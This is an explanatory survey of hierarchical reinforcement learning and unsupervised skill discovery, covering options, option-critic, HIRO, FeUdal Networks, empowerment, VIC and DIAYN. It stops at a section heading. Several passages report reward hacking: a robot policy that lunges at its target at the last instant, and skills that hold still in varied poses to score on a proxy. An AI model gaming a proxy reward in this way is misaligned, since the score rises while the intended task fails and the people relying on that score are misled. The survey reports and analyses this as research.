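# Unsupervised skill discovery as a replacement for hand-designed action abstractions

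## Actions, options and skills: what is designed by hand and what could be learned

Unsupervised skill discovery is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. With these methods, an agent practises before anyone gives it a task and learns a set of behaviours, such as several ways of walking or routes to several places, that it can use when a task arrives. The older practice, still common, is for engineers to build such behaviours by hand. Skill discovery aims to spare them that work, though it may not remove their influence.

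### A robot crossing a room

A four-legged robot has to reach a point on the far side of a room. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (Cui, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller for such a robot, the 12-joint Unitree A1, and the numbers here come from its set-up. Fifty times a second, the controller receives the body's speed and rate of turning, which way is down, the angle and speed of every joint, and the previous command. To cross a room, it would also need the target's position. A *state* is a description complete enough to predict what comes next without memory of what came before. The controller then outputs 12 numbers, which set a target angle for each joint. These 12 numbers together are one *primitive action*, the smallest decision the agent can make. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions.

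After every action the robot also receives a *reward*, a single number. Suppose the reward is 1 at the moment the robot arrives and 0 at all other times. The agent tries to maximize its *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less: G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. The states, actions, rewards, γ and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process*, the field's standard mathematical model. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

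If the crossing takes 12 seconds, the policy makes 600 decisions, outputting 7,200 numbers in total, and gets a reward only after the last one. With γ at 0.99, that reward of 1 is worth about 0.0024 at the starting point. An untrained policy that moves the joints at random will almost certainly never get across, so it has no reward to learn from. Even if it got across by luck, the learning algorithm would still have to work out which of the 600 commands helped it cross.

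### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed a way for an agent to choose whole courses of action, called *options*, instead of single steps. An option has three parts, written ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option, the policy π picks the primitive actions while the option runs, and the termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. One of their examples is a hand-written routine for docking a mobile robot at its battery charger. The robot may start the routine only where the charger is in sight, and the routine ends once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses the same triple.

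A *high-level policy* selects one of the options available in the current state, and that option's own policy then controls the joints. After each step the option ends with probability β, and when it ends, the high-level policy chooses again. The robot in the room might choose to stand up, walk to the table, go round it, walk to the target and stop. The agent then has to get five decisions right for this task instead of 600, although the motors still receive all 600 commands. *Q-learning*, a common method, estimates the value of each choice from the value of the state it leads to, so the effect of the reward spreads back towards the start one choice at a time, now across only five choices. Discounting still accounts for elapsed time, because the value of whatever follows an option that lasts k steps is multiplied by γᵏ.

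Many later methods simplify the triple by letting an option start anywhere and stop after a fixed number of steps (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025, *Discovering Temporal Structure*), which leaves only the policy to specify. In most work on skill discovery, a *skill* is an option of this kind. The agent selects a skill by setting a variable, usually written z, that the policy receives along with the state.

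Sutton and colleagues showed that good options can speed up planning on a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They wrote eight options by hand, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its exits, and computed the value of every cell for reaching a goal. With primitive actions alone, correct values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep of the calculation, but with the hallway options and a goal in a hallway, two sweeps gave accurate values for the whole grid.

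Klissarov and colleagues describe three main gains from options. Exploration improves because an agent that commits to walking to the door ends up somewhere new, while one that picks a random action at every step mostly stays near where it started. Credit assignment gets easier because credit is shared among fewer decisions. Options also transfer between tasks, so a robot that can already walk to a door can use the same option in the next task.

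### The "how" inside the action set

The standard advice in reinforcement learning textbooks is to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded only for winning. If it is also rewarded for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. The reward for the robot in the room follows this advice, since the robot receives it only for arriving.

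Ready-made options also prescribe how a robot does its task. In a typical arrangement, described in *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026), the navigation policy outputs three numbers (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate), and a separately trained walking policy carries them out. *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (2026) observes that the walking layer now works well enough for engineers to take it for granted. But whoever chose those three numbers also decided that the robot will cross the room by moving its body at a commanded velocity. A high-level action that a person has built or specified in this way is a *hand-designed action abstraction*, and it limits behaviour even when the reward specifies only the goal.

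Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, measured how tight that limit can be. They trained one policy in simulation to follow velocity commands and another to control the joints directly, rewarding the second for being near a target point only in the last second of a six-second episode. They then found the hardest terrain that each could cross 95% of the time. The velocity follower managed gaps of 0.15 metres and pits 0.1 metres deep, compared with 1.2 and 0.95 metres for the other policy. A robot must change speed before and after a jump, and velocity tracking penalises those changes. The comparison probably overstates the limit somewhat, because the velocity follower received a constant command of one metre per second, which a better high-level policy might have varied. Rudin and colleagues also had to supplement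 the arrival reward with penalties for high torque and for stalling and, early in training, a bonus for moving towards the target.

A designer can leave more decisions to the robot while still choosing the interface by hand. *Skill-Nav* (2025) replaces velocity commands with waypoints, arguing that a robot that only has to reach the next point can choose its own gait.

Ready-made options restrict an agent, and they can also slow its learning if the set is poor, or if the set is good but the agent receives it at the wrong time. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the four-room grid and gave a learner four flawless options, one for reaching each doorway, along with all its primitive actions. It learned more slowly than an agent with no options. Early in learning, the agent chose at random, and whenever it chose an option,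 it went to a doorway at least five steps from the goal and lost any progress its single steps had made.

Jong and colleagues could fix the problem either by withholding the options for the first 20 episodes or by making them unavailable in the room that held the goal, though the second fix requires knowing where the goal is. They also found that an agent that only replayed its stored experience improved as much as one that used the same replay to build options. Some of the gains that earlier work credited to discovered options may therefore have come from the replay.

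If options replace the primitive actions entirely, an agent with only doorway options can behave optimally only when the goal is in a doorway. Klissarov and colleagues, who cite Jong's paper for both drawbacks, give the example of a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, which a fixed door-opening skill does not include. Sutton and colleagues had already pointed out that primitive actions can eventually do as well as any set of options, so options can speed up learning but cannot improve the best attainable result.

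Yet one of the fastest learners in Jong's experiments could use only options in three of the rooms and only primitive actions in the room with the goal, which left it far fewer situations to explore. Removing actions helps a great deal when they are the right ones, but in that experiment someone who knew the task chose which ones to remove.

### Learning the options instead

The obvious proposal is to let the agent construct its own options. Klissarov and colleagues call this *option discovery* and define it as the problem of specifying ⟨I, π, β⟩ for every option in a set. They also warn of a common pitfall: discovering the structure of a single task can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a *flat* agent, which uses only primitive actions. The extra experience and computation are worthwhile if the agent will reuse its options across many tasks, and this expected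 reuse is the reason for learning skills before any task exists.

Advocates say that learning removes the designer's assumptions. Cui and colleagues present skill discovery as a way to avoid the work of tuning rewards for each behaviour and collecting demonstrations to imitate. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) say that their method greatly reduces human engineering effort. Their robots learned to crawl, climb, leap over gaps and jump off vertical walls.

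The rival view is that skill discovery only moves the designer's assumptions elsewhere. An agent with no task still needs something to optimise, and a person has to choose this *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer really wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives an example in which a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, but is rewarded only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0), although its true score is lower (1 against 2). If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the kitchen is still left out.

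Much of skill discovery uses *mutual information* as its proxy, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the robot picks one of four skills at random, each equally likely. Someone who has not seen the robot has 2 bits of uncertainty about which skill it picked. If each skill takes the robot to a different corner of the room, seeing its position identifies the skill, so the mutual information between skill and position is 2 bits. If all four skills leave it in the middle of the room, seeing its position does not help identify the skill, and the mutual information is zero. In symbols, I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill Z before seeing the state S, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An agent that maximises this quantity should therefore learn skills that an observer can tell apart.

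*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent does well by the proxy but poorly by the true objective, which is also how *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises the term. Rudin and colleagues found that when the rewarded period at the end of an episode was too short, their robot's policy learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last instant, which would have made a real robot crash. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may follow any policy, including ones that act partly at random, every proxy can rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

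That result depends on which policies the agent can reach, so hand-made options have an advantage here. An agent confined to a small set of options can reach fewer policies, which leaves fewer pairs of policies that the proxy could rank wrongly. The same restriction that keeps a robot from leaping a gap may also keep it from throwing itself at the target.

Reward hacking is harder to spot when there is no task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the usual warning sign as a proxy score that rises while independently measured performance falls, though an exploit can also raise the score and leave performance unchanged. Skill discovery has no task performance to measure, so researchers have to choose another measure. Cui and colleagues used *state coverage*, here the share of the range of body velocities and tilts that 100 learned skills visited between them. They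 trained several versions with a mutual-information reward, each using a *discriminator*, a network that guesses from the robot's motion which skill is running. When a single discriminator saw all the motion data, including joint angles, the reward climbed fastest, but most of the skills were the robot standing still in different poses, and coverage was 22.2%. Standing still can earn as much of this reward as walking, since four distinguishable poses earn the same 2 bits as walks to four corners.

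Coverage was 42.9% with a discriminator that received only the body's velocities. It reached 58.7% when Cui and colleagues used three discriminators, one for velocities, one for tilt, and one for joint angles and speeds. They chose this division by hand, along with six weighted penalties on things like collisions and torque.

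## Options learned from task reward and subgoals, 1999 to 2019

The hand-written options on the four-room grid worked because Sutton and colleagues already knew that doorways mattered. From around 2001, researchers tried to have the agent find such places itself. Their programs searched the agent's experience for *subgoals*, places worth reaching, and used ordinary reinforcement learning to learn how to reach them.

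### Doorways and other bottlenecks

McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for *bottlenecks*, states that successful paths share. Their method sorts the agent's recorded paths into those that reached the goal and those that did not, then gives every state a score, its *diverse density*. Klissarov and colleagues write the score as

DD(s) = ∏ P(s ∈ τ) over successful paths × ∏ (1 − P(s ∈ τ)) over failed paths,

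where P(s ∈ τ) is the fraction of path τ that the agent spent in state s. A doorway on the way to the goal lies on every successful path and on few failed ones, so it scores high. The starting cell also lies on every successful path, but the failed paths contain it too, and the second product pulls its score down. Each state above a threshold becomes a subgoal. The agent then learns an option that earns a reward of 1 for getting there and stops on arrival.

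Other researchers worked without success labels and represented the environment as a graph, with states as nodes and single-step moves as links. Q-Cut, by Menache and colleagues (2002), finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal would cut the start off from the goal. Şimşek and Barto (2008) scored each state by its *betweenness*, which measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a third test, relative novelty, which compares how new the states just after a given state are with those just before it. This test identifies states that lead to unfamiliar parts of the environment, but only if someone has chosen a suitable threshold.

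All of these methods define useful behaviour as reaching a particular place, and most favour narrow places. This works well in a building with doors, but much less well for a robot dog in one open room, because a trot and a leap differ in movement rather than location.

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that McGovern and Barto's method and a related one by Stolle and Precup need the agent to solve the task at least once first, so they cannot help it find the first reward. The graph methods need an explicit list of states, which a robot with 12 continuously moving joints does not have. Later methods approximate the graph's structure with neural networks.

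### A manager and a worker

Dayan and Hinton had proposed a different arrangement in 1993, *feudal reinforcement learning*. It splits the agent into a manager, which chooses subgoals, and a worker, which learns to achieve them by whatever means it finds. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built both as neural networks and trained them on Atari games from the screen image. At each time step:

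1. A shared network compresses the screen, and the manager turns the result into a vector s, its own learned description of the state.
2. The manager outputs a goal g, a vector of length 1 in the same space. The goal is a direction to move in, with no end point.
3. The worker sums the last ten goals, squeezes the sum into 16 numbers and combines these with its own output to get a probability for each joystick move. The squeezing step has no constant term, which stops the worker from learning to ignore the manager.
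4. The worker receives an intrinsic reward for how well the state's recent movement lined up with the goals.

That reward is

r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1 to c,

where c is the manager's horizon, ten steps in the experiments. The cosine is 1 when the state moved in the goal's direction, 0 when it moved at right angles to it and −1 when it moved the opposite way.

The manager learns from the task reward alone. If the return after a goal exceeds the manager's forecast, the update turns that goal towards the direction in which the state moved over the next c steps, and if the return falls short, it turns the goal away from that direction. Vezhnevets and colleagues kept the worker's training signal out of the manager because the goal g would otherwise become just another internal variable and no longer represent a direction.

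The worker maximised the task return plus α times the intrinsic return, with α between 0 and 1. A version that received only the intrinsic reward did worse.

The main demonstration was on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player must get past lethal traps to fetch a key before scoring anything. The agent solved the first room within 200 million observations, against more than 300 million for a flat agent with memory, and later scored up to 2,600 points. Two of its learned subgoals were roughly at the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had specified by hand. The flat agent did better on Breakout, Seaquest and Alien. The curves also somewhat overstate every method's typical performance, since each one shows the top five of 100 runs with randomly drawn settings.

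The cosine reward ignores how far the state moved, so a small movement in the right direction earns as much as a large one. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) describes a related problem for Director, a later feudal agent. An ordinary cosine between state and goal encourages the worker to stay near the origin of the learned space, where a tiny movement is enough to point the state vector toward any goal. Director's reward therefore shrinks when the two vectors differ in length.

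### HIRO and raw coordinates

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, did without the learned space altogether. In their method, HIRO, the manager's goal is a desired change in the robot's own observations, and the worker's reward is

r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖,

minus the straight-line distance between the state the manager asked for and the state the robot reached. Say a simulated four-legged "ant" stands at x = 2 and the manager asks for +5, so the target is x = 7. A step to 2.5 earns −4.5. The goal then becomes +4.5, which keeps the target at 7, and after ten steps the manager picks a new one.

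Here the worker's reward does depend on distance, measured in raw state coordinates. People still made several design decisions, although Nachum and colleagues present this as a generic choice that needs no manual design of goal spaces. The goal covers positions and joint angles but not velocities, so the manager can set a target position for the ant but not a target speed. The manager can request changes of up to 10 units across the floor, 0.5 in height and 1 in the torso's orientation. Because the reward formula sums squared differences, a large requested movement across the floor will usually outweigh everything else. The formula also does not account for walls. If the target lies behind one, the worker gets more reward by pressing against the wall than by starting the long way round, so the manager has to learn to place its targets accordingly.

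HIRO also had to deal with a worker whose behaviour changed during training. A goal of "+5" that produced a stumble early in training may produce a steady walk later, which makes old experience misleading for the manager. Nachum and colleagues relabelled each old record with whichever of ten candidate goals would make the current worker most likely to repeat the recorded actions.

HIRO's simulated ant reached the end of a U-shaped maze in 99% of tests. It pushed a block out of its path in 92%, and in 66% it pushed a block into a chasm and walked across it. Success fell to zero on all three tasks when a learned goal space, as in FeUdal Networks, replaced the raw coordinates. With FeUdal Networks' cosine reward, success was 16%, 6% and 7% on the three tasks, in the same order.

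Differences between the tasks partly explain this lopsided result. The ant's state was a short list of positions and speeds, which is close to ideal for learning to cross a floor, whereas the FeUdal Networks agents had only a screen image. Nachum and colleagues also had to rebuild the FeUdal components because no official code was available.

### Option-critic

Feudal methods still need a special reward for the worker. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) removed both that reward and subgoals. In its *option-critic* method, the designer sets only the number of options. The method uses the task return to train the high-level policy, the policy inside each option, and the termination function β, which determines when each option stops.

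The policies inside the options learn much as a flat policy does. An action becomes more likely in proportion to the value of taking it in this state while this option is running. The termination rule was the new part. When the agent arrives in state s′ with option ω running, the value of its position is

U(ω, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, ω) + β(s′) V(s′),

where Q(s′, ω) is the value of carrying on with ω and V(s′) is the value of letting the high-level policy choose afresh. Their difference, A(s′, ω) = Q(s′, ω) − V(s′), is the *advantage* of carrying on. Bacon and colleagues proved that the gradient of the return with respect to the termination parameters is

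−Σ μ(s′, ω) · ∇β(s′) · A(s′, ω),

with μ weighting each state and option by how often, and how soon, the agent meets them together. If carrying on is worth 5 and a fresh choice is worth 4, the advantage is +1 and the update makes stopping less likely. If carrying on is worth only 3, stopping becomes more likely.

On the four-room grid, Bacon and colleagues gave the agent four or eight options with no preset behaviour and a goal in one doorway. Terminations clustered near the doorways, although the agent had not been told about them. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal to a random cell in the lower right room, and the option-critic agent recovered faster than two flat agents, averaged over 350 runs. On Atari, an agent with eight options beat DQN, the standard flat agent of the time, on three games out of four. With only two options on Seaquest, a submarine game, one option specialised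 in going up and the other in going down. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the same gradients to networks that divide their work among specialised sub-networks.

### Two collapses and a price on switching

Without added constraints, option-critic tends to collapse into what is effectively a flat agent. Vezhnevets et al. and Nachum et al. both describe two ways this happens. The options may stop after every step, so that the high-level policy has to choose again each time, or a single option may run for the whole episode while the rest go unused.

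Both collapses can happen even when training works correctly. Primitive actions are enough to reach the best possible return, so an agent that maximises return has no reason to prefer long options or to use several. The termination gradient also favours short options. If the high-level policy always picks the option with the highest value, V(s′) equals that value, and no option can have a positive advantage. The update then pushes every option except the current best towards stopping and never pushes any towards continuing. Bacon and colleagues saw their options shrink and added 0.01 to the advantage to lengthen them again.

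Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified that fix in *When Waiting is not an Option*. They argued that because choosing an option takes computation, an agent with limited computing power should incur a *deliberation cost* η each time it switches. In the gradient, A(s′, ω) becomes A(s′, ω) + η, so the agent keeps an option unless a new choice is better by more than η. Longer options spread the cost over more steps. With a discount of 0.99, the cost averages about 0.11η per step for an option that continues with probability 0.9 at each step, compared with η for one that always stops after one step.

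Without the cost, the rate of stopping climbed to 100% on Atari. With it, the agent playing Amidar, a maze-like game, held on to its options along the corridors and switched at intersections. The scores, for the version in which only the immediate switch counts, were:

| Switching cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
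| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

Penalizing option switches clearly improves scores on Asterix and Hero, but the best size for the penalty is uncertain. In a second version, which also penalizes future switches, the Asterix score rose from 700 at a penalty of η = 0.01 to 8,700 at 0.025, then fell to 2,450 at 0.03. Such large differences between nearby settings may be mostly noise.

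This fix adds a number that must be set by hand, the cost η. Harb and colleagues chose their range of η to fit the typical size of the values in these games, and they note that a game with frequent, large rewards would need a larger η. The designer no longer specifies where options end, but choosing η indirectly sets how long they last. The cost discourages options from ending too soon, but raising it makes the other collapse more attractive, because a single option that never ends never incurs the cost.

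Later work has tried to remove the fixed cost. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces it with a cost that the agent learns separately for each state and option. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019) instead replaced the advantage, training each option to end in as predictable a state as possible. This new proxy does not measure whether the predictable state is worth reaching.

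### How much of the gain is exploration

By 2019 hierarchical agents were solving ant tasks on which flat agents made no progress, but the reason was unclear. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, separated the standard explanations. Hierarchy might make training easier, because the high-level policy learns over longer stretches of time or because "go two metres left" is a better unit to learn about than joint torques. Or it might improve exploration, for the same two reasons. They tested these explanations on four tasks in which the ant walks through a maze or pushes blocks, mostly using HIRO, the strongest hierarchical method they had.

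HIRO's ten-step interval sets both how long the manager holds a goal while collecting experience and how long a stretch of experience it learns from. In experiments that varied the two separately, any learning interval above one step worked about equally well. Holding goals for longer during exploration helped on three of the four tasks, but not enough to explain the large gap between HIRO and a flat agent.

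The next experiment used a flat "shadow" agent, trained alongside HIRO on a mixture of 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. If hierarchy made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have lagged behind. When it learned from rewards summed over three steps, it roughly matched HIRO on every task except the maze, where it was slightly worse. A flat agent with the same three-step rewards but only its own experience made almost no progress because it lacked good data.

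The last experiment tested two ways to collect good data without a hierarchy. Explore & Exploit trained one flat agent on the task and another to reach random goals, and randomly chose between them at regular intervals. Switching Ensemble trained five flat agents on the task reward and switched among them. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration, and that flat agents could get that exploration benefit too. Jong and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about options a decade earlier.

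Calling these alternatives "flat" is slightly generous. Five policies that take turns for several steps at a time closely resemble five options under a high-level policy that chooses at random, and performance fell when the team merged the separate networks into one. The experimenters also chose x and y coordinates as goals because they suited the tasks. The result still undercuts the usual argument for learning options within a single task, but not the argument for reusing them on later tasks, which Nachum and colleagues acknowledged they did not test.

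### No reward, no options

When a robot crossing a room is rewarded only on arrival, every option has an estimated value of zero until the robot first arrives. Every advantage is therefore zero, and option-critic has no signal to learn from. Adding a deliberation cost only pushes the agent to keep running its current option.

Denser reward is not always enough either. Nachum and colleagues tried several versions of option-critic on the navigation tasks in their 2018 HIRO experiments, which rewarded the ant at every step for being closer to its target, but none worked. They explained that options trained only on the task reward struggled to learn to walk. HIRO's worker does better because it receives its distance reward from the first step. The manager is trained only on task reward, so it cannot learn which goals are better until some arrives.

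The other gap was reuse, since nothing in the task return favours an option that will be useful for a different task. Option-critic recovered quickly when the goal moved on the four-room grid, which is encouraging, but the four rooms stayed the same. Klissarov and colleagues describe later transfer tests of this kind as usually changing some component of a task the agent has already learned.

In one variant of HIRO, Nachum and colleagues trained the worker for two million steps on random goals, froze it, and then trained the manager on the task. This variant did better than standard HIRO on a simple task of gathering apples and avoiding bombs, but worse on the harder navigation tasks. Nachum and colleagues attributed the worse results to different stages of those tasks needing different ways of moving.

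## Skills learned by being told apart, 2016 to 2020

From 2016, several groups trained skills without a task reward, which option-critic needs, or a target to move towards, which HIRO's worker needs. They rewarded the agent when the skill it was following could be identified from where it went. The idea grew out of an older measure of how much control an agent has.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, objected that engineers had to design and adjust a separate utility function for every case. They proposed one quantity for any agent with motors and sensors. They treated the agent's actions as messages sent into the world and its later sensor readings as messages received, and defined *empowerment* as the most information this channel can carry. For an agent that starts in state s and takes n actions,

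E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the sequence of actions.

In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. A robot on an open grid that can stay put or step in four directions can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. At the end of a blind corridor it can only stay or step back, which gives 1 bit.

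Empowerment rates states and does not produce skills. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates *potential* empowerment, the most influence an agent could have from a state, from *effective* empowerment, the influence that a particular set of skills has. A hiker maximising potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, while one maximising effective empowerment walks down a different trail each time. Skill-discovery methods of this kind maximise only effective empowerment, generally from a fixed starting state.

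### Variational Intrinsic Control

In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) used the measure to train options. Their objective is the mutual information between the option an agent follows and the state in which the option ends.

Suppose option 1 always leads to one place, and options 2 and 3 both lead to another. Gregor and colleagues would say that the agent effectively has only two options. If it picks each of the three equally often, the mutual information between option and destination is 0.92 bits. If it picks option 1 half the time and splits the other half between 2 and 3, the mutual information rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two destinations.

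Using options instead of action sequences also corrected a flaw in the older measure, which assumed that the agent commits to all n actions in advance. Gregor and colleagues built a grid like a checkerboard, in which only left and right moves are safe on one colour and only up and down moves on the other. An unsafe move sends the agent to a corner that it rarely escapes, and a safe move sometimes fails. An agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on and ends up in the corner, so the older measure rates a narrow, safe corridor above the checkerboard beside it. An agent that looks before each step can cross the checkerboard safely. On a noisy four-room grid, 25 cells on a side, Gregor and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably reach about 46 different end states if they observed their position before each action, and about 5 if they chose all their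 actions in advance.

In the basic version of VIC, the agent picks an option and follows it to the end, and a second network predicts which option it was from the first and last states. The option earns more reward when the network assigns it a higher probability. With 30 options on a small grid where random pushes disturbed a fifth of the steps, each option learned to head for its own region.

The method was fragile, however. It worked with simple linear models but failed with neural networks unless Gregor and colleagues froze the reward for a while as the policy learned, then froze the policy while updating the reward. It also discouraged exploration. When an option reaches a place the agent has never visited, the guessing network has not yet learned to link that place to the option, so the reward is low.

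A second version avoided separate options by training the network to infer the agent's individual actions from the final state. Agents trained this way could reach about 403 end states on a noiseless four-room grid, and could produce about 1,200 arrangements of three movable blocks on a 6 × 6 grid. However, *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) proved that randomness in the environment biases this version's reward and causes training to settle below the maximum.

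### The bound, line by line

The word "variational" refers to an approximation that all these methods share. Computing the mutual information exactly requires p(z|s), the true probability that skill z was running, given that the agent is in state s. This probability can't be computed directly because it depends on how often every skill visits every state, so the methods train a network q(z|s) to estimate it. The argument below uses E for an average over skills and the states they visit.

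1. By definition, I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).
2. Writing out the second term gives H(Z) + E[log p(z|s)].
3. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm changes nothing: H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)] + E[log (p(z|s) / q(z|s))].
4. The last term is an average, over states, of the *KL divergence* from p to q. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree.
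5. Dropping that term can therefore only lower the total, so I(Z;S) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)].
6. Since H(Z) = −E[log p(z)], the right-hand side equals E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

The agent can compute every term of the expression in the last line, so reinforcement learning can maximise it as a reward. Training q to guess better narrows the gap between the two sides, and training the skills raises the lower side.

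### Diversity is All You Need

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, used this bound in the method that became the usual reference point, DIAYN. They hypothesised that useful skills must "maximize coverage over the set of possible behaviors". Some skills in the set might be useless, such as random twitching, but the others would then have to differ from twitching. Their full objective is

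F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

The first term rewards skills that determine which states the agent visits. The second rewards randomness in the actions of all the skills taken together. The third penalises skills that differ in their actions but not in their states. A person watching a robot arm cannot tell how hard it grips a cup if the cup does not move, so grip force alone should not count as a difference. Because I(A;Z|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z), two terms cancel and leave

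F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

Eysenbach and colleagues fix the first term at its maximum by picking skills with equal probability, and they use a discriminator to optimise the second through the bound above. The third term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. They maximise it with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a built-in bonus for random actions. The bonus encourages exploration and also pushes the skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly stays recognisable only if it keeps well away from the states other skills visit.

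That leaves a reward at every step of

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

With two equally likely skills and a discriminator that gives 90% probability to the correct one, the reward is log 0.9 − log 0.5 = 0.59, using natural logarithms. The reward is zero at 50% and −1.61 at 10%. If the two skills never share a state, the true mutual information is log 2 = 0.69. The reward at 90% is 0.10 lower because the states would justify a probability of 100%.

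Training repeats four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, pick a skill z at random and keep it until the end, for up to 1,000 steps.
2. At each step, the policy receives the state and z and chooses an action. The discriminator reads the state, and its probability for z sets the reward.
3. Soft actor-critic adjusts the policy to earn more reward while keeping its actions random.
4. The discriminator trains on the same states, with the skill that was really running as the correct answer.

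Eysenbach and colleagues call DIAYN a cooperative game because both of its networks do better when the skills move apart. In some other unsupervised methods, one network gains when the other fails, which can make training unstable. For two skills on a square grid, they calculated that splitting the floor into two equal halves, with each skill wandering evenly over its own half, is the best solution apart from a small loss along the border. The randomness bonus favours short borders, so it also favours splits at bottlenecks such as doorways, which earlier researchers had to search for explicitly.

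Cooperation also has a drawback, because nothing in the game discourages an easy solution. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable even if they don't differ in any way a person would care about. They used the randomness bonus to counter this.

The fixed, equal choice among skills was another departure from VIC, which can learn how often to pick each option. When VIC learns these probabilities, a skill that the discriminator recognises with 90% confidence gets picked three times as often as one it recognises with 30%, so it receives more practice and its advantage grows. Eysenbach and colleagues found that learning the probabilities cut the effective number of skills about tenfold, similar to option-critic's collapse to a single option. However, Gregor and colleagues had also used fixed probabilities in their 30-option experiment,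 so the contrast applies to what VIC's equations allow more than to how they ran it.

### What the skills were good for

In DIAYN, a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do backflips and fall on its face. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged ant learned to walk along many curved paths but never in a straight line, so none of its skills scored well on the standard task of running forward. Some hopper and half-cheetah skills earned a large task reward, although the agents had never received that reward in training.

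Eysenbach and colleagues tested the skills on later tasks in two main ways. In one, they took the best-scoring skill for each benchmark task and continued training it on the task reward. This was faster than starting from random weights on all three robots. The comparison leaves out the steps spent on discovery, on the assumption that practice without reward takes negligible resources or serves many tasks.

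DIAYN also froze its skills and trained a high-level policy to choose among them. The half-cheetah had to bound over hurdles, and the ant had to visit five waypoints in order, at the corners of a four-metre square, with a reward of 1 for each and nothing in between. The policy picked a new skill every 10 steps for the half-cheetah and every 100 steps for the ant. On both tasks, the hierarchy beat three non-hierarchical algorithms, including one with an exploration bonus. DIAYN had learned its skills before training on either task, so these experiments tested the kind of reuse that the studies of option-critic and HIRO had mostly not tested.

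Results like these raised strong hopes that agents could learn widely useful skills without a task reward. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) set the task reward to zero for a hopper and a two-legged walker and trained a group of policies only to differ from one another. Hopping and walking still emerged, and the paper concluded that diversity is "a strong signal for learning interesting skills". Gregor and colleagues had claimed more broadly that learning to control an environment gives an agent universal knowledge for many tasks, much as learning to model data does for other kinds of machine learning. Other researchers testing these ideas at the same time got less encouraging results.

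### VALOR: reading the whole path

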